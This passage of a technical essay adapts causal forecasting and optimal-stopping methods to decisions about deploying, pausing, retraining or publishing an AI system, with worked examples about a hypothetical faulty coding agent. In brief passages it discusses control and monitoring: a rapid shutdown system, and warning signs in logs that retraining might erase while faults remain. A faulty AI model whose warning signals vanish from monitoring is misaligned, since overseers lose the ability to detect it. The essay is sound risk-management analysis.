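A forecast for a woman in labour concerns one patient, two possible actions and a birth that will be over within 72 hours. An AI release has no such natural boundaries, so the developer has to decide whether the forecast covers one conversation or all of society, when to stop counting incidents, and what keeps running during a pause. Luijken and colleagues ask forecasters to specify five elements. A developer could specify them for an AI release, but no published work appears to have done so. The translation below is therefore original, and nobody has tried it on a real release.

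Some published work comes close. *Just Trial Once* (2025) and *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) both define the outcome patients would have if a hospital deployed a model that was not in the original trial. In *CENTRY* (2026), Banerjee and Raju define AI risk as the expected amount of harm over a stated period, and stress that the same system can carry different risks in different settings. But their formula has no term for what the developer does later, so it doesn't specify whether the system stays deployed after a warning.

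### The five elements for a release

The table's example is an invented coding agent, a system that writes and runs software. Customers use it over the internet, and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

| Element | What to specify | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The versions, users and setting the forecast is for | Agents that have passed the developer's tests, offered to business customers, with unpublished weights |
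| Decision moments | When the developer will make or reconsider its choice | The day of release, the first of each month, and the day after any warning sign |
| Intervention options | Each action, how long it lasts, and which safeguards and uses it includes | Deploy for a month; end customer access but let staff continue; retrain and redeploy |
| Outcome and horizon | The harm and the time by which it counts | A break-in to an outside company's network, by the agent or with its help, within two months of release |
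| Predictors | What the developer knows at the decision moment | Test results, safeguards, number of customers, complaints and warning signs so far |

The formula for the childbirth case carries over with small changes:

P(Yₕ(aₖ, …, a_K) = 1 | X̄ₖ, Zₖ = 1, Āₖ₋₁)

Each action aₖ is now to deploy, pause or retrain. Zₖ = 1 means no incident has occurred and the developer still has a choice to make.

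Retraining has no equivalent in childbirth. Test results from an old version of a system may be weak evidence about the retrained one, whereas a woman is still the same patient after a caesarean. One solution is to treat the developer's product as the patient and each retraining as a treatment. The history X̄ₖ must then record which version produced each reading.

The population a forecast covers has to include people who use the system in ways the developer did not intend. A forecast that covers only paying customers with ordinary tasks can be accurate for them and still miss the users who worry the developer most. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

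Luijken and colleagues also tell forecasters to ask whether the options being compared need different definitions of the outcome. For AI releases, the danger is that the same definition will miss more incidents under one option than under another. A developer can see what customers do on its own servers but not what people do with a downloaded copy. If it counts only the incidents it detects, publishing the weights will look safer than hosting the system.

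### Sessions, customers, versions and society

The unit is whatever has the incident or escapes it, and each unit suits a different decision.

| Unit | Risk | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Session | That one conversation or task leads to harm | Whether to block a request or tighten a filter |
| Customer | That an incident occurs at one customer | Whether to give or withdraw that customer's access |
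| Version | That at least one incident occurs anywhere through this version | Whether to deploy, pause or retrain |
| Society | That this kind of harm occurs at all, from any source | What regulators should allow, and whether one developer's pause makes people safer |

Suppose a faulty AI system has a 10% chance of causing an incident in each month of deployment. If customers run 100 million sessions a month, about one session in a billion is harmful. A developer that tested the system on a million sessions would have roughly a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, because models now serve hundreds of millions of people.

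Converting the risk per month into the risk over a longer period requires knowing what the months have in common. In this example, there is a 20% chance that the system is flawed, and a flawed system has a 10% chance of an incident each month, so the average monthly risk is 2%. A forecaster who treats each month as a fresh 2% chance will get 38% over two years. The correct figure is 18%, because every month involves the same system, and if that system is sound it will never cause an incident. Forecasters can make the same mistake with sessions and customers.

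Choosing customers as the unit gives the developer many cases to compare. But incidents often harm people who are not customers, such as the victims of a fraud planned with the system's help, and a count of incidents at customers would miss these harms.

Published models of AI's risks to society usually compare two states of the world. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk of an attack when criminals make no significant use of AI, and again when all the attackers in the scenario use it fully. The difference may help a government see how much AI adds to cybercrime, but a developer cannot use it to estimate what its own release would add, because no single developer can bring about either state. For some harms, the comparison cannbe made at all. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws its no-AI estimates largely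 from historical frequencies, and notes that there is no such baseline for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

### Actions a developer can take back

Luijken and colleagues distinguish one-time interventions, such as surgery, from sustained ones, such as taking a drug over time. Publishing a model's weights is a one-time intervention, while hosting a model is a sustained one because the host decides every day whether to continue.

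| Action | What the developer can reverse | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Host the system | It can cut off access | Harm already done, and whatever users made with the system |
| Publish the weights | It can only stop distributing its own copy | Every copy that others have downloaded, with or without safeguards |
| Pause | It can release the system later | Whatever happened in the meantime, including rivals' releases |
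| Retrain | It can return to the old version if it kept the weights | Harm that the new version did while in use |

Cutting off access can be very fast. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a system that lets OpenAI halt any of its research tasks within 35 seconds of deciding to. If the control system fails, it blocks all requests until it works again. Stopping quickly limits further harm, but it does not recover stolen data.

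Like a caesarean, publication can't be undone, but a caesarean ends the labour whose risk the team was forecasting, whereas publication makes the exposure permanent. The developer can't withdraw a published system, so there is no forecast for "publish, then withdraw on a warning". Publication also needs a forecast over a longer period, because nobody can end the system's use after two months. For the possibly faulty system, the risk is 3.8% over two months of continuous use and 14.4% over a year. Even the 14.4% figure holds only if the monthly risk stays the same once people can remove the safeguards.

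Publishing a system also can't be undone, whereas a developer that only hosts it this month can still publish it next month. The value of keeping that option open depends on benefits and drawbacks that an algorithm for finding the best time to act has to weigh.

### What happens if the developer does not deploy

A forecast of the risk under "pause" needs to specify the action as fully as a forecast under "deploy" does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes company policies that allow pausing deployment or further development, which are different actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates three stages: research in closed-off environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A company could pause the last and continue the other two. If staff keep using a faulty system, or agents in training can still reach the internet, some risk remains during the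 pause.

Rivals also keep releasing systems during a pause. The developer doesn't control these releases, so the forecaster has to predict them, as with usual practice in the hospital. The forecaster can instead make an assumption about them, such as "no comparable system appears before March", as long as they state it next to the result.

The alternative to using AI is often a person doing the same job. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) compares a decision made with AI to the one the same person would have made without it. Its main example is a radiologist who looks for cancer in scans. In the paper's illustrative figures, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. The radiologist finds 160 of these cancers with the AI and would find 145 without it. The net gain of 15 is the 25 cancers she finds only because of the AI, minus the 10 she misses only because of it.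 Lehner and Yeo call those 10 errors counterfactual misses, and they also count false alarms that she would not have raised on her own.

Lehner and Yeo then ask whether a clinic would want to use the AI. On their scale, the AI raises the expected value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 per patient. But a missed cancer usually leads to a review, which may conclude that the radiologist would have found it without the AI. They give such a miss an extra penalty of 30 and an 80% chance of coming to light. When a cancer is found because of the AI, they put the chance that anyone notices why at 1%. With these effects, the clinic's expected value is about 0.15, lower than without the AI, although its patients are better off.

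The numbers are invented, but Lehner and Yeo have a real case in mind. In September 2023, a study reported that Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven taxis. The study was not independent, as it appeared on Cruise's own blog. About a week later, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet as it pulled over. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, took the taxis off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo argue that the accident did not contradict the safety statistics, and that it mattered so much because a human driver would not have made that mistake.

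The risks under each strategy aren't enough to assign this kind of blame. A forecaster can compare those risks using only the two totals, 160 and 145, but to count the cancers missed because of the AI, the forecaster must also know how often the radiologist would have decided differently about the same patient without it. She cannot read the same scan both with and without help, and the two totals are compatible with anything from 0 to 40 such misses per 1,000 patients. Similarly, a developer may know that deployment raises the risk of an incident without knowing whether a particular incident would have happened anyway.

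Lehner and Yeo also show by simulation that "deploy" can be too vague. When the simulated radiologist accepted all of the AI's confident verdicts, the clinic did worse than it would have without the AI in cases where she and the AI often disagreed. When she ignored the AI's confident all-clears and read those scans herself, both the clinic and the patients gained. The AI was the same under both policies, so a forecast that leaves out how people will use the system may not describe either one.

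When a new AI system would replace an older process, the natural comparison is between the two. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MARIA* that the correct answers needed to score both are often missing, even for processes long assumed to be safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for a single prediction, counting only the harm that releasing it adds over withholding it.

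AI companies use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that a system adds over some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. In October 2025 they found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to the competitor baseline. Some of this wording may have changed since, as Constantin (2026) reports for one of the six in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

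Measuring each new model's risk against a baseline that moves with the industry can hide a rise in total risk. If each of ten successive models adds one percentage point, every increase looks minor, but together they add ten points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this and finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same concern about open-weight releases, where each release would be used to excuse the next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that if companies also include the systems they expect from rivals in the baseline, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

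The argument for comparing a system's risks with those of rival systems is that strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. According to Williams and colleagues, this argument holds only if criminals know about the rival system, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The argument fails for most accidents. If twice as many people use systems that give bad medical advice, more people will probably be harmed, whichever company released its system first.

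Marginal risk can also make a dangerous developer look almost harmless. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The total risk is 87.5%, and if one of them stops, it is still 75%. That developer's marginal risk is therefore 12.5 percentage points, a quarter of the risk it would pose alone. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing the total risk under each option along with the difference, so that readers can see how much its choice matters and judge whether the total is acceptable.

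### Two months with a system that may be faulty

The invented system from above, with its 20% chance of a fault, can illustrate how these choices affect a forecast. In its first month of deployment it may also give a warning sign, such as an odd pattern in its logs. The probability of a warning is 50% if the system is faulty and 5% if it is sound, and a faulty system is no more likely to give one in a month with an incident than in a month without. The developer decides whether to deploy at the start and reconsiders after a month. Out of 10,000 such systems, 2,000 would be faulty, and the first month would divide them as follows:

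| After month one | Systems | Faulty | Incidents in month two if all stay deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 200 | 200 | already counted |
| No incident, warning | 1,300 | 900 | 90 |
| No incident, no warning | 8,500 | 900 | 90 |

The risks at the start follow from these counts:

| Strategy | Incidents per 10,000 systems | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy for one month only | 200 | 2.0% |
| Deploy for both months | 200 + 90 + 90 = 380 | 3.8% |
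| Deploy, withdraw on a warning | 200 + 90 = 290 | 2.9% |
| Deploy, then usual practice, which acts on 40% of warnings | 200 + 90 + 54 = 344 | 3.4% |

The 2.0% figure is the full risk for a developer that will certainly stop after a month, but only the first month's risk for any other developer. It also applies to a developer that waits a month and then deploys, if the two-month horizon stays fixed. Waiting appears to halve the risk only because it removes a month of exposure. If the horizon instead runs for two months from the day of release, the risk is 3.8% whenever the developer deploys.

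The 3.8% estimate is appropriate for a developer that can't or won't withdraw the system, such as one that has published the weights. It overstates the risk for a developer that will respond to warnings.

The 2.9% holds only if the developer responds to every warning by withdrawing the system completely at the end of the month. The rule prevents 90 incidents, only half of those in the second month, because half of the faulty systems never give a warning. To prevent them, the developer withdraws 1,300 systems, 400 of which are sound. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the losses from withdrawal, which the forecast does not include.

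A forecast under usual practice, such as the 3.4%, holds only for a company with the same habits as those in the record. The risk is 3.1% for a company that acts on 80% of warnings. Both figures assume that companies act on warnings equally often whether the system is faulty or sound.

After a month without an incident, the developer can update. A quiet month on its own says little, since 1,800 of the remaining 9,800 systems are faulty, or 18% compared with 20% at the start. The warning says much more:

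- Without a warning, 900 of 8,500 systems are faulty (10.6%), so the risk of an incident next month is 1.1%.
- With a warning, 900 of 1,300 are faulty (69.2%), so the risk is 6.9%.

The 1.1% and 6.9% risks cover one further month of deployment, so they cannot be compared with the two-month figures. A rise to 6.9% does not show that the original forecast was wrong, because that forecast allowed for 13% of systems ending up in this position. A risk of 1.1% does not mean the system is free of faults, because more than one in ten of the systems that stayed silent are faulty, and their risk adds up if they remain in use.

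The 6.9% should be compared with the risk that remains during a pause, which is zero only if the pause stops everything. Suppose employees keep using the system, and their use has a 2% monthly chance of causing an incident if the system is faulty. The risk during the pause is then 1.4%. Suppose instead that internal use stops, but a rival's system has a separate 5% chance of causing the same kind of incident next month. Society's risk is 11.6% if the developer stays in the market and 5% if it pauses. If the pause sends customers to the rival and raises the rival's risk to 7%, society's risk falls only to 7%. The developer's own incident risk falls from 6.9% to zero whether or not customers switch.

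Suppose retraining, the remaining option, repairs 60% of faulty systems and breaks 5% of sound ones. Of the 1,300 systems that gave a warning, 360 of the 900 faulty ones stay faulty and 20 of the 400 sound ones become faulty. That leaves 380 faulty systems, and a risk of 2.9% for the next month. The earlier figure for withdrawing on a warning is also 2.9%, but only by coincidence, since it covers two months seen from the start. On that same basis, retraining after a warning and redeploying at once has a two-month risk of 3.3%, compared with 2.9% for withdrawing and 3.8% for carrying on.

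Retraining helps much less if there was no warning. It lowers next month's risk only from 1.1% to 0.9%, because fewer systems have faults to repair and more are sound systems that retraining could break. If the chance of a fault is below about 7.7%, retraining makes an incident more likely.

The 2.9% for the retrained version is only as reliable as the 60% and the 5%, which describe past retrainings. It is doubtful that anyone can estimate such figures for a handful of large releases. The warning sign may also stop working. If it still works after retraining, a further month with no warning and no incident lowers the monthly risk to 1.6%. But retraining may have removed the odd pattern from the logs of every system, including those that are still faulty. The absence of a warning then carries no information, and the risk is 2.7%, though a developer that still trusts the sign will believe it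 is 1.6%.

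## Solving for the best time to act

For a system with a 20% chance of a fault, withdrawing it if there is a warning lowers the two-month risk of an incident from 3.8% to 2.9%, but also takes some sound systems away from their users. Forecasting both risks correctly isn't enough to choose between the strategies, because the forecasts leave out what deployment is worth and how bad an incident would be. If people weigh these in their heads each time, nobody can check whether they do it consistently.

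The alternative is to assign a value to each outcome and compute the strategy with the highest average value. An algorithm can then search more strategies than people could compare by hand.

Statisticians also call a dynamic strategy a dynamic treatment regime. Optimal stopping is a simpler problem, in which the decision-maker acts only once and chooses when. Examples include selling a share, starting a drug and permanently withdrawing an AI system.

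### Deploying, withdrawing or testing first

Suppose each month of deployment adds 1 unit of value and an incident removes L units. If L is 20, an incident cancels the benefit of 20 months of deployment. Only a system's first incident counts, and an incident does not by itself end deployment.

The developer can also test the system privately in the first month, then deploy it in the second month only if no warning appears. We assume for now that testing cannot cause an incident and produces warnings at the same rates as deployment, in half of faulty systems and 5% of sound ones.

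| Strategy | Average months deployed | Risk | Expected value | Best when L is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy for both months | 2 | 3.8% | 2 − 0.038L | below 15.6 |
| Deploy, withdraw on a warning | 1.86 | 2.9% | 1.86 − 0.029L | 15.6 to 52.6 |
| Test for a month, deploy if no warning | 0.86 | 1.0% | 0.86 − 0.01L | 52.6 to 86 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0% | 0 | above 86 |

The usual way to solve such a problem is to start with the last decision and work backwards. Of 10,000 systems deployed in the first month, 1,400 give a warning. Keeping these in use for the second month is worth 1,400 and causes 90 more incidents, so the developer should withdraw them if L is above 1,400/90, or 15.6. Excluding the 100 of them that have already had an incident would lower the threshold to 14.4. Keeping the other 8,600 systems in use also causes 90 incidents, but withdrawing them makes sense only if L is above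 8,600/90, or 95.6.

The developer can then choose what to do in the first month, knowing how it will respond in the second. Deploying at once instead of testing adds 10,000 months of use and raises the number of incidents from 100 to 290, so it is the better choice if L is below 10,000/190, or 52.6. If L is above 86, the 100 incidents that remain after testing do more harm than the 8,600 months of use do good.

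### Learning a rule from past cases

The example gives every probability in advance. Much of the work on optimal stopping also assumes a known model, or that the decision-maker can see what would have happened either way, as an investor can follow a share price without buying the share. But doctors' records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. *Learning When-to-Treat Policies* (Nie, Brunskill and Wager, 2020) presents a method that uses such records to learn when to start treatment and which treatment to choose.

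Each record covers T time steps and contains the patient's readings, the action at each step and a final outcome Y, where higher is better. A patient starts at most one treatment and stays on it. The same method can learn when to stop treatment if the labels "treated" and "untreated" are swapped, so in principle it could learn when to withdraw an AI system.

With a single treatment, the method needs two quantities for a patient who has history s at step t and is still untreated:

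- now(s, t) = E[Y | history s, treatment starts at t], the value of acting now;
- next(s, t) = E[now(S, t + 1) | history s, no treatment at t], the value of acting next period, where S is the history including the next readings.

The value of acting next period is the value of a one-step delay. It assumes that treatment will start then, whatever the new readings show, so it excludes the value of being able to reconsider.

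The difference between the two is the advantage of starting now over starting one step later. Nie and colleagues add up these differences to find what a rule π is worth compared with never treating anyone:

V(π) − V(never) = E[ Σ (now(Sₜ, t) − next(Sₜ, t)) ]

The sum runs from the step at which the rule starts treatment until step T, and the expectation is over how patients would develop if they stayed untreated. Suppose the value of starting is 10 at step 1, 8 at step 2 and 5 at step 3, and the value of never starting is 4. The differences between consecutive values are 2, 3 and 1. The intermediate values cancel when these differences are added, so a rule that starts at step 1 gains 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 over never treating, and a rule that starts at step 2 gains 3 + 1 = 4.

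So three differences are enough to calculate the value of every rule in this example. With real patients, the differences depend on the readings, but the analyst still estimates them only once and then adds up the ones that apply under each rule. Older methods that combine outcome models with weighting require a new outcome model for every rule, which makes it hard to search through thousands of rules.

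Nie and colleagues turn the formula into an estimate in three steps:

1. Estimate the two values, and the probability of each action given the history, using any suitable machine-learning method. Each patient's estimates come from models fitted to other patients.
2. Correct the estimated differences with the outcomes of patients who did start at that step or the next. Apply inverse probability weights to patients who are still untreated, because the formula averages over people whom nobody treats.
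3. Add up the corrected differences for each rule in a chosen class, and pick the rule with the highest total.

The correction protects against some errors in the outcome models, but errors in the weights for remaining untreated can still bias the result. The method also assumes consistency, exchangeability and positivity at every step.

Rules must also persist. If treatment is due to start on day 5 under a rule and nobody starts it, it must still be due on day 6. Nie and colleagues note that this makes no sense for a patient who has died, and they adapt the method for patients who reach a state in which treatment is impossible. Similarly, a developer that has published an AI system's weights can no longer withdraw the system.

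They tested the method only on simulated patients. In the first simulation, a treatment improves a health measure but has a downside, and the rule determines when to stop it over ten steps. In the second, cancer patients can start a mild treatment that shrinks the tumour or an invasive one that removes it but damages their general health. The method and the weighting approach could choose only among simple threshold rules, such as "stop when the reading passes a threshold that changes over time". A third approach, fitted Q-iteration, works backwards from the last step, as in the AI example, and can learn a rule of any shape. The table gives the average value, over 50 runs, of the rules each approach learned.

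| Simulation | Records | Nie and colleagues | Weighting alone | Fitted Q-iteration | Best threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to stop, noisy readings | 250 | 0.748 | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| When to stop, noisy readings | 30,000 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.754 | 0.779 |
| When to stop, exact readings | 250 | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| When to stop, exact readings | 30,000 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.803 |
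| Two treatments, noisy readings | 250 | 0.117 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.254 |
| Two treatments, noisy readings | 20,000 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.254 |

The method did best with noisy readings and few records. With exact readings, fitted Q-iteration beat even the best threshold rule, because the best possible rule was not a simple threshold. But the rules fitted Q-iteration produces are harder to read, which matters if a board or regulator has to approve them.

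The new method's advantage over weighting is clearer in its estimates of each rule's value. In the first simulation with noisy readings and 250 records, its average squared error was 0.107, compared with 0.328 for weighting alone. An older method was slightly more accurate for judging a single rule fixed in advance, so a developer that wants only the risk under one stated strategy has no reason to prefer the new method.

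In the second simulation, the rules learned from 250 records achieved less than half the value of the best threshold rule, even though treatment was randomised. Under favourable conditions, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many records.

### What waiting is worth

The argument that delay has a value of its own comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when development was irreversible and the benefits of preservation were uncertain. Someone who may learn more about those benefits later should place extra value on preserving the land now, and will overlook that value if they plan as though they will learn nothing more. This holds even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

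The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn during the delay. Economists who study business investment have a related idea, the option to delay an investment, and Fisher (1997) examined how the two are connected in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

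Publishing the weights of the possibly faulty system is an irreversible commitment of this kind. Suppose L is 50 and we count only the first two months, although a published system will stay in use for longer.

- Publishing now is worth 2 − 0.038 × 50 = 0.10.
- Waiting a month and then publishing, having learned nothing, is worth 1 − 0.02 × 50 = 0.
- Testing for a month and publishing only if there is no warning is worth 0.86 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.36.

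A developer will wait if it takes the chance to learn into account and publish now if it doesn't. The quasi-option value of waiting is 0.36 − 0 = 0.36. For any L between 40.7 and 52.6, the chance to learn changes the best decision from publishing to waiting.

This quantity differs from the value of the test itself, which is only 0.26 because the test raises the value of the best available plan from 0.10 to 0.36. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value and the value of information in the whole decision are distinct, though one sets a bound on the other. Some of his conclusions change when development can be partial, as when a developer gives a system to a few customers.

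If the developer hosts the system instead, it can withdraw the system after a warning, which removes most of the reason to wait. Deploying at once and withdrawing on a warning is worth 0.41 at the same L, more than testing first.

Waiting also loses its value if the developer learns nothing from it. Suppose the odd pattern in the logs appears only when real customers use the system. A month's delay then leaves the developer with the same 20% chance of a fault and one month less of deployment, worth 1 − 0.02L. Whenever this is positive, deploying at once and withdrawing on a warning is worth more. The developer should now deploy at once for any L between 15.6 and 64.1, and never deploy above 64.1. Without the test, immediate deployment becomes the best choice between 52.6 and 64.1, and between 64.1 and 86 the developer gives up a system that a test could have made worth deploying. In a staged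 release, the developer looks for the warning at lower risk by first exposing a small group of users to the system.

Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a simplified climate decision in which waiting brings better information about warming, but the carbon dioxide emitted meanwhile stays in the atmosphere for centuries. In this example, waiting is better when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while acting early is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near.

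Two models of AI policy also count harm during a delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) studies a head start, in which selected defenders get access to a system before its weights are published. The model subtracts a penalty for each year of delay and the harm that accumulates before release. A longer head start makes defenders more likely to have the system in place, but with diminishing returns.

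*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when a developer should insert an extra period of safety research. Early research protects more of the later development, but later research can use stronger AI systems and has less time to go out of date. In this model, postponing the research is worthwhile only if those gains outweigh both the protection lost in the meantime and any extra danger during the research period. If research is equally productive at all times and its results never go out of date, doing it first is best.

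### Switching models and piloting AI

Two recent papers solve for the best time to make business decisions about AI. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) considers an organisation that already uses one prediction model and gains access to a new kind of data. A challenger model that uses the new data may eventually be better, but at first it has few examples to learn from. At each review, the organisation can switch to the challenger, discard it, or continue collecting data.

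Over T periods with n new cases in each, switching at time t is worth:

V(t) = n(T − t)G(t) − cnT − cₛ

G(t) is the challenger's gain per case over the old model, c is the cost of the new data per case, and cₛ is the one-time cost of switching. Waiting increases G(t) as the challenger learns but leaves fewer periods, T − t, in which to use the challenger.

Digalakis and colleagues assume that the gain approaches its limit g* along a standard learning curve, G(t) = g* − g₀(nt)^(−α), where g₀ measures how far behind the challenger starts and α measures how fast it learns. When the horizon T is long, the best time to switch grows in proportion to T^(1/(1+α)). If α is 1, a horizon four times as long doubles the best waiting time. If α is 0.5, the same change multiplies the waiting time by about 2.5. The two costs don't depend on t, so they determine whether to switch but not when.

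An organisation doesn't know its learning curve in advance. Digalakis and colleagues prove that if it stops after a time proportional to about T^(2/3), where T is the horizon, and then chooses reliably between switching and discarding, its expected loss compared with perfect foresight grows more slowly than T. The loss per period therefore shrinks as the horizon lengthens.

They tested several rules on 705,302 loans from the lending platform LendingClub. The old model used seven facts about each loan and borrower, and the challenger used 29. They ran each rule on 30 samples of the data, with eight reviews, the first after 500 loans and the last after 127,500. In hindsight, the best time to switch was around the fourth review in a scenario where the challenger learned quickly and was expensive to train, and around the sixth in one where it learned more slowly and was cheap to train.

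- A single evaluation at the fourth review did well in the first scenario but came too early in the second.
- A rule that looked only at current performance sometimes discarded a good challenger because its first results were noisy.
- A rule that projected the recent rate of improvement forward, with an allowance for noise, came close to perfect foresight in both.

In this model, training costs rose with the amount of data used, so waiting made training more expensive, and higher costs moved the best time to switch earlier. Whether to switch and when to switch are separate questions only in the simpler model.

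The researchers could measure G(t) by scoring both models on the same past loans, whichever model the lender had used. An AI developer can't do this for a retrained version before releasing it, because that version has no record of incidents.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Deployment earns money at once, but the installed system captures only a fraction ρ of later progress in AI. A pilot costs p and earns nothing directly, but the company learns how to use AI from it. After a pilot or a wait, the company sees how far AI has advanced and deploys only if that is profitable.

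A pilot is at least as good as waiting if p is no greater than the value its lessons are expected to add to the later decision. If progress becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same, piloting and waiting both become more valuable, because the company can decline to deploy if progress disappoints. The value of deploying now doesn't change.

| Expected level of AI (now 1) | Share of progress captured, ρ | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
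|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

The pilot in these examples costs 0.12. At an expected level of 1.8, it would still beat waiting if it cost up to about 0.22. With the same expected progress, a company should pilot if its system is hard to upgrade and deploy if its system is easy to upgrade.

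Tewari chose the values for illustration and did not estimate them from companies. He discloses that he works for a firm that invests in AI. For a hazardous release, the more serious problem is that his model caps the loss from a pilot at the pilot's cost, p. A pilot of a faulty coding agent can cause a break-in at another company, and the loss would then far exceed p.

### Disputed losses and unreliable successors

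Luijken and colleagues' doubts about optimal rules in medicine also apply here. The recommendation depends on a utility function that people may dispute, and on later decision-makers following the rule. Disputes over losses may be harder to settle for AI releases than in a hospital, because the people who gain from deployment are often not the ones an incident would harm. Suppose an incident causes society a loss of 60, and the developer bears only a quarter of it. The developer should deploy for both months if L is its own loss of 15, but test first if L is the full 60.

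People don't need to agree on the exact value of L, only on which range it falls in. Someone who puts L at 20 and someone who puts it at 50 should both choose to deploy the system and withdraw it if there is a warning. Comparing the forecasts informally also requires weighing benefits against incidents, and publishing the thresholds at least shows where a disagreement would change the decision. But the thresholds also depend on the forecasts. If a faulty system's monthly chance of an incident is 5% instead of 10%, all three thresholds roughly double. When people disagree widely about both the loss and the probabilities, the calculation may not narrow the choice at all.

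The calculation can include the second objection. Suppose the people in charge next month will act on only 40% of warnings from the deployed system. Deploying is then worth 1.944 − 0.0344L, which is 0.22 at L = 50, about half of the 0.41 it would be worth if they followed the rule. Testing first is worth 0.36, assuming the developer still heeds a warning from a test, so it is now the better choice. Testing first becomes better once L passes 44.4, compared with 52.6 for a developer that follows the rule.

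The 40% is a forecast of how people will behave, and they may be under commercial pressure that past records don't reflect. Tewari recommends deciding in advance which observable condition turns a pilot into a deployment and which ends it. For a hosted AI system, the developer could also name the person who has to withdraw it. A developer that can't credibly make such a commitment should use the value it expects given how its actual successors are likely to behave, even if that means testing a system that the ideal rule would deploy today.

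## Releasing in stages under a limit on losses

If the warning sign appears only in real use, a developer that would lose 70 units of value in an incident should not deploy the possibly faulty system to everyone at once, even if it would withdraw the system after a warning. But it could give the system to a tenth of its customers in the first month, and to all of them in the second if there is no warning. If this cuts the first month's incident risk to a tenth without changing the chance of a warning, the two-month risk falls from 2.9% to 1.2%, and the system is worth deploying, with a value of 0.13.

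In a staged release, a developer releases a system to successively larger groups of users and makes a decision before each expansion. This works only if the developer can learn what it needs to know from a small group. If the warning also becomes ten times less likely, the plan has a 2.1% risk and is worth −0.37.

### Choosing the first users at random

Software companies routinely release updates in stages. Apple's App Store lets developers spread an update over seven days. Many companies also choose the early users at random and compare them with users who still have the old version. *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) links this practice to the successive phases of clinical trials, and *Safe Velocity* (2020) describes how Microsoft does it for its Office programs.

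If the developer selects users at random, exchangeability doesn't depend on knowing why some users got the new version and others didn't. If customers volunteered instead, the early group might consist of enthusiasts who do well with any version. Positivity holds too, because every user in the pool had a chance of getting the new version. The developer needs no record of past systems, since each release produces its own evidence.

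The comparison estimates the average effect of giving a user the new version instead of the old one. It does not estimate the total risk, because the difference is zero if both versions help fraudsters equally. The results may also stop applying if the developer repairs a fault between stages.

### Setting a loss budget

A developer that enlarges the group too quickly exposes many users to a fault, and one that does so too slowly withholds a useful system. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose a rule for choosing the size of each group. At stage t, some users get the new version at random. Each user i has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the new version and Y(0) with the old one, where higher is better. The outcome might be the number of tasks a customer completes that week. The cost of the stage is the sum of the effects on the exposed users, and the cumulative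 cost adds up the stages:

rₜ = Σ (Yᵢₜ(1) − Yᵢₜ(0))

Rₜ = r₁ + … + rₜ

A negative sum is a loss. Before the release, the developer sets a budget B, which is also negative, and a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable probability of using up the budget. Over T stages, the release must satisfy:

P(R_T ≤ B) ≤ δ

The method uses the unexposed users to estimate how the exposed ones would have done with the old version.

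The developer then divides the tolerance among the stages. If Δₜ is the share for stage t, the shares must satisfy:

1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T) ≤ δ

The chance of still being within budget after a stage is at least (1 − Δₜ) times the chance before it, so the chance of being within budget after every stage is at least the product of these factors. With a total tolerance of 5% and equal shares for five stages, each Δₜ is 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.02%.

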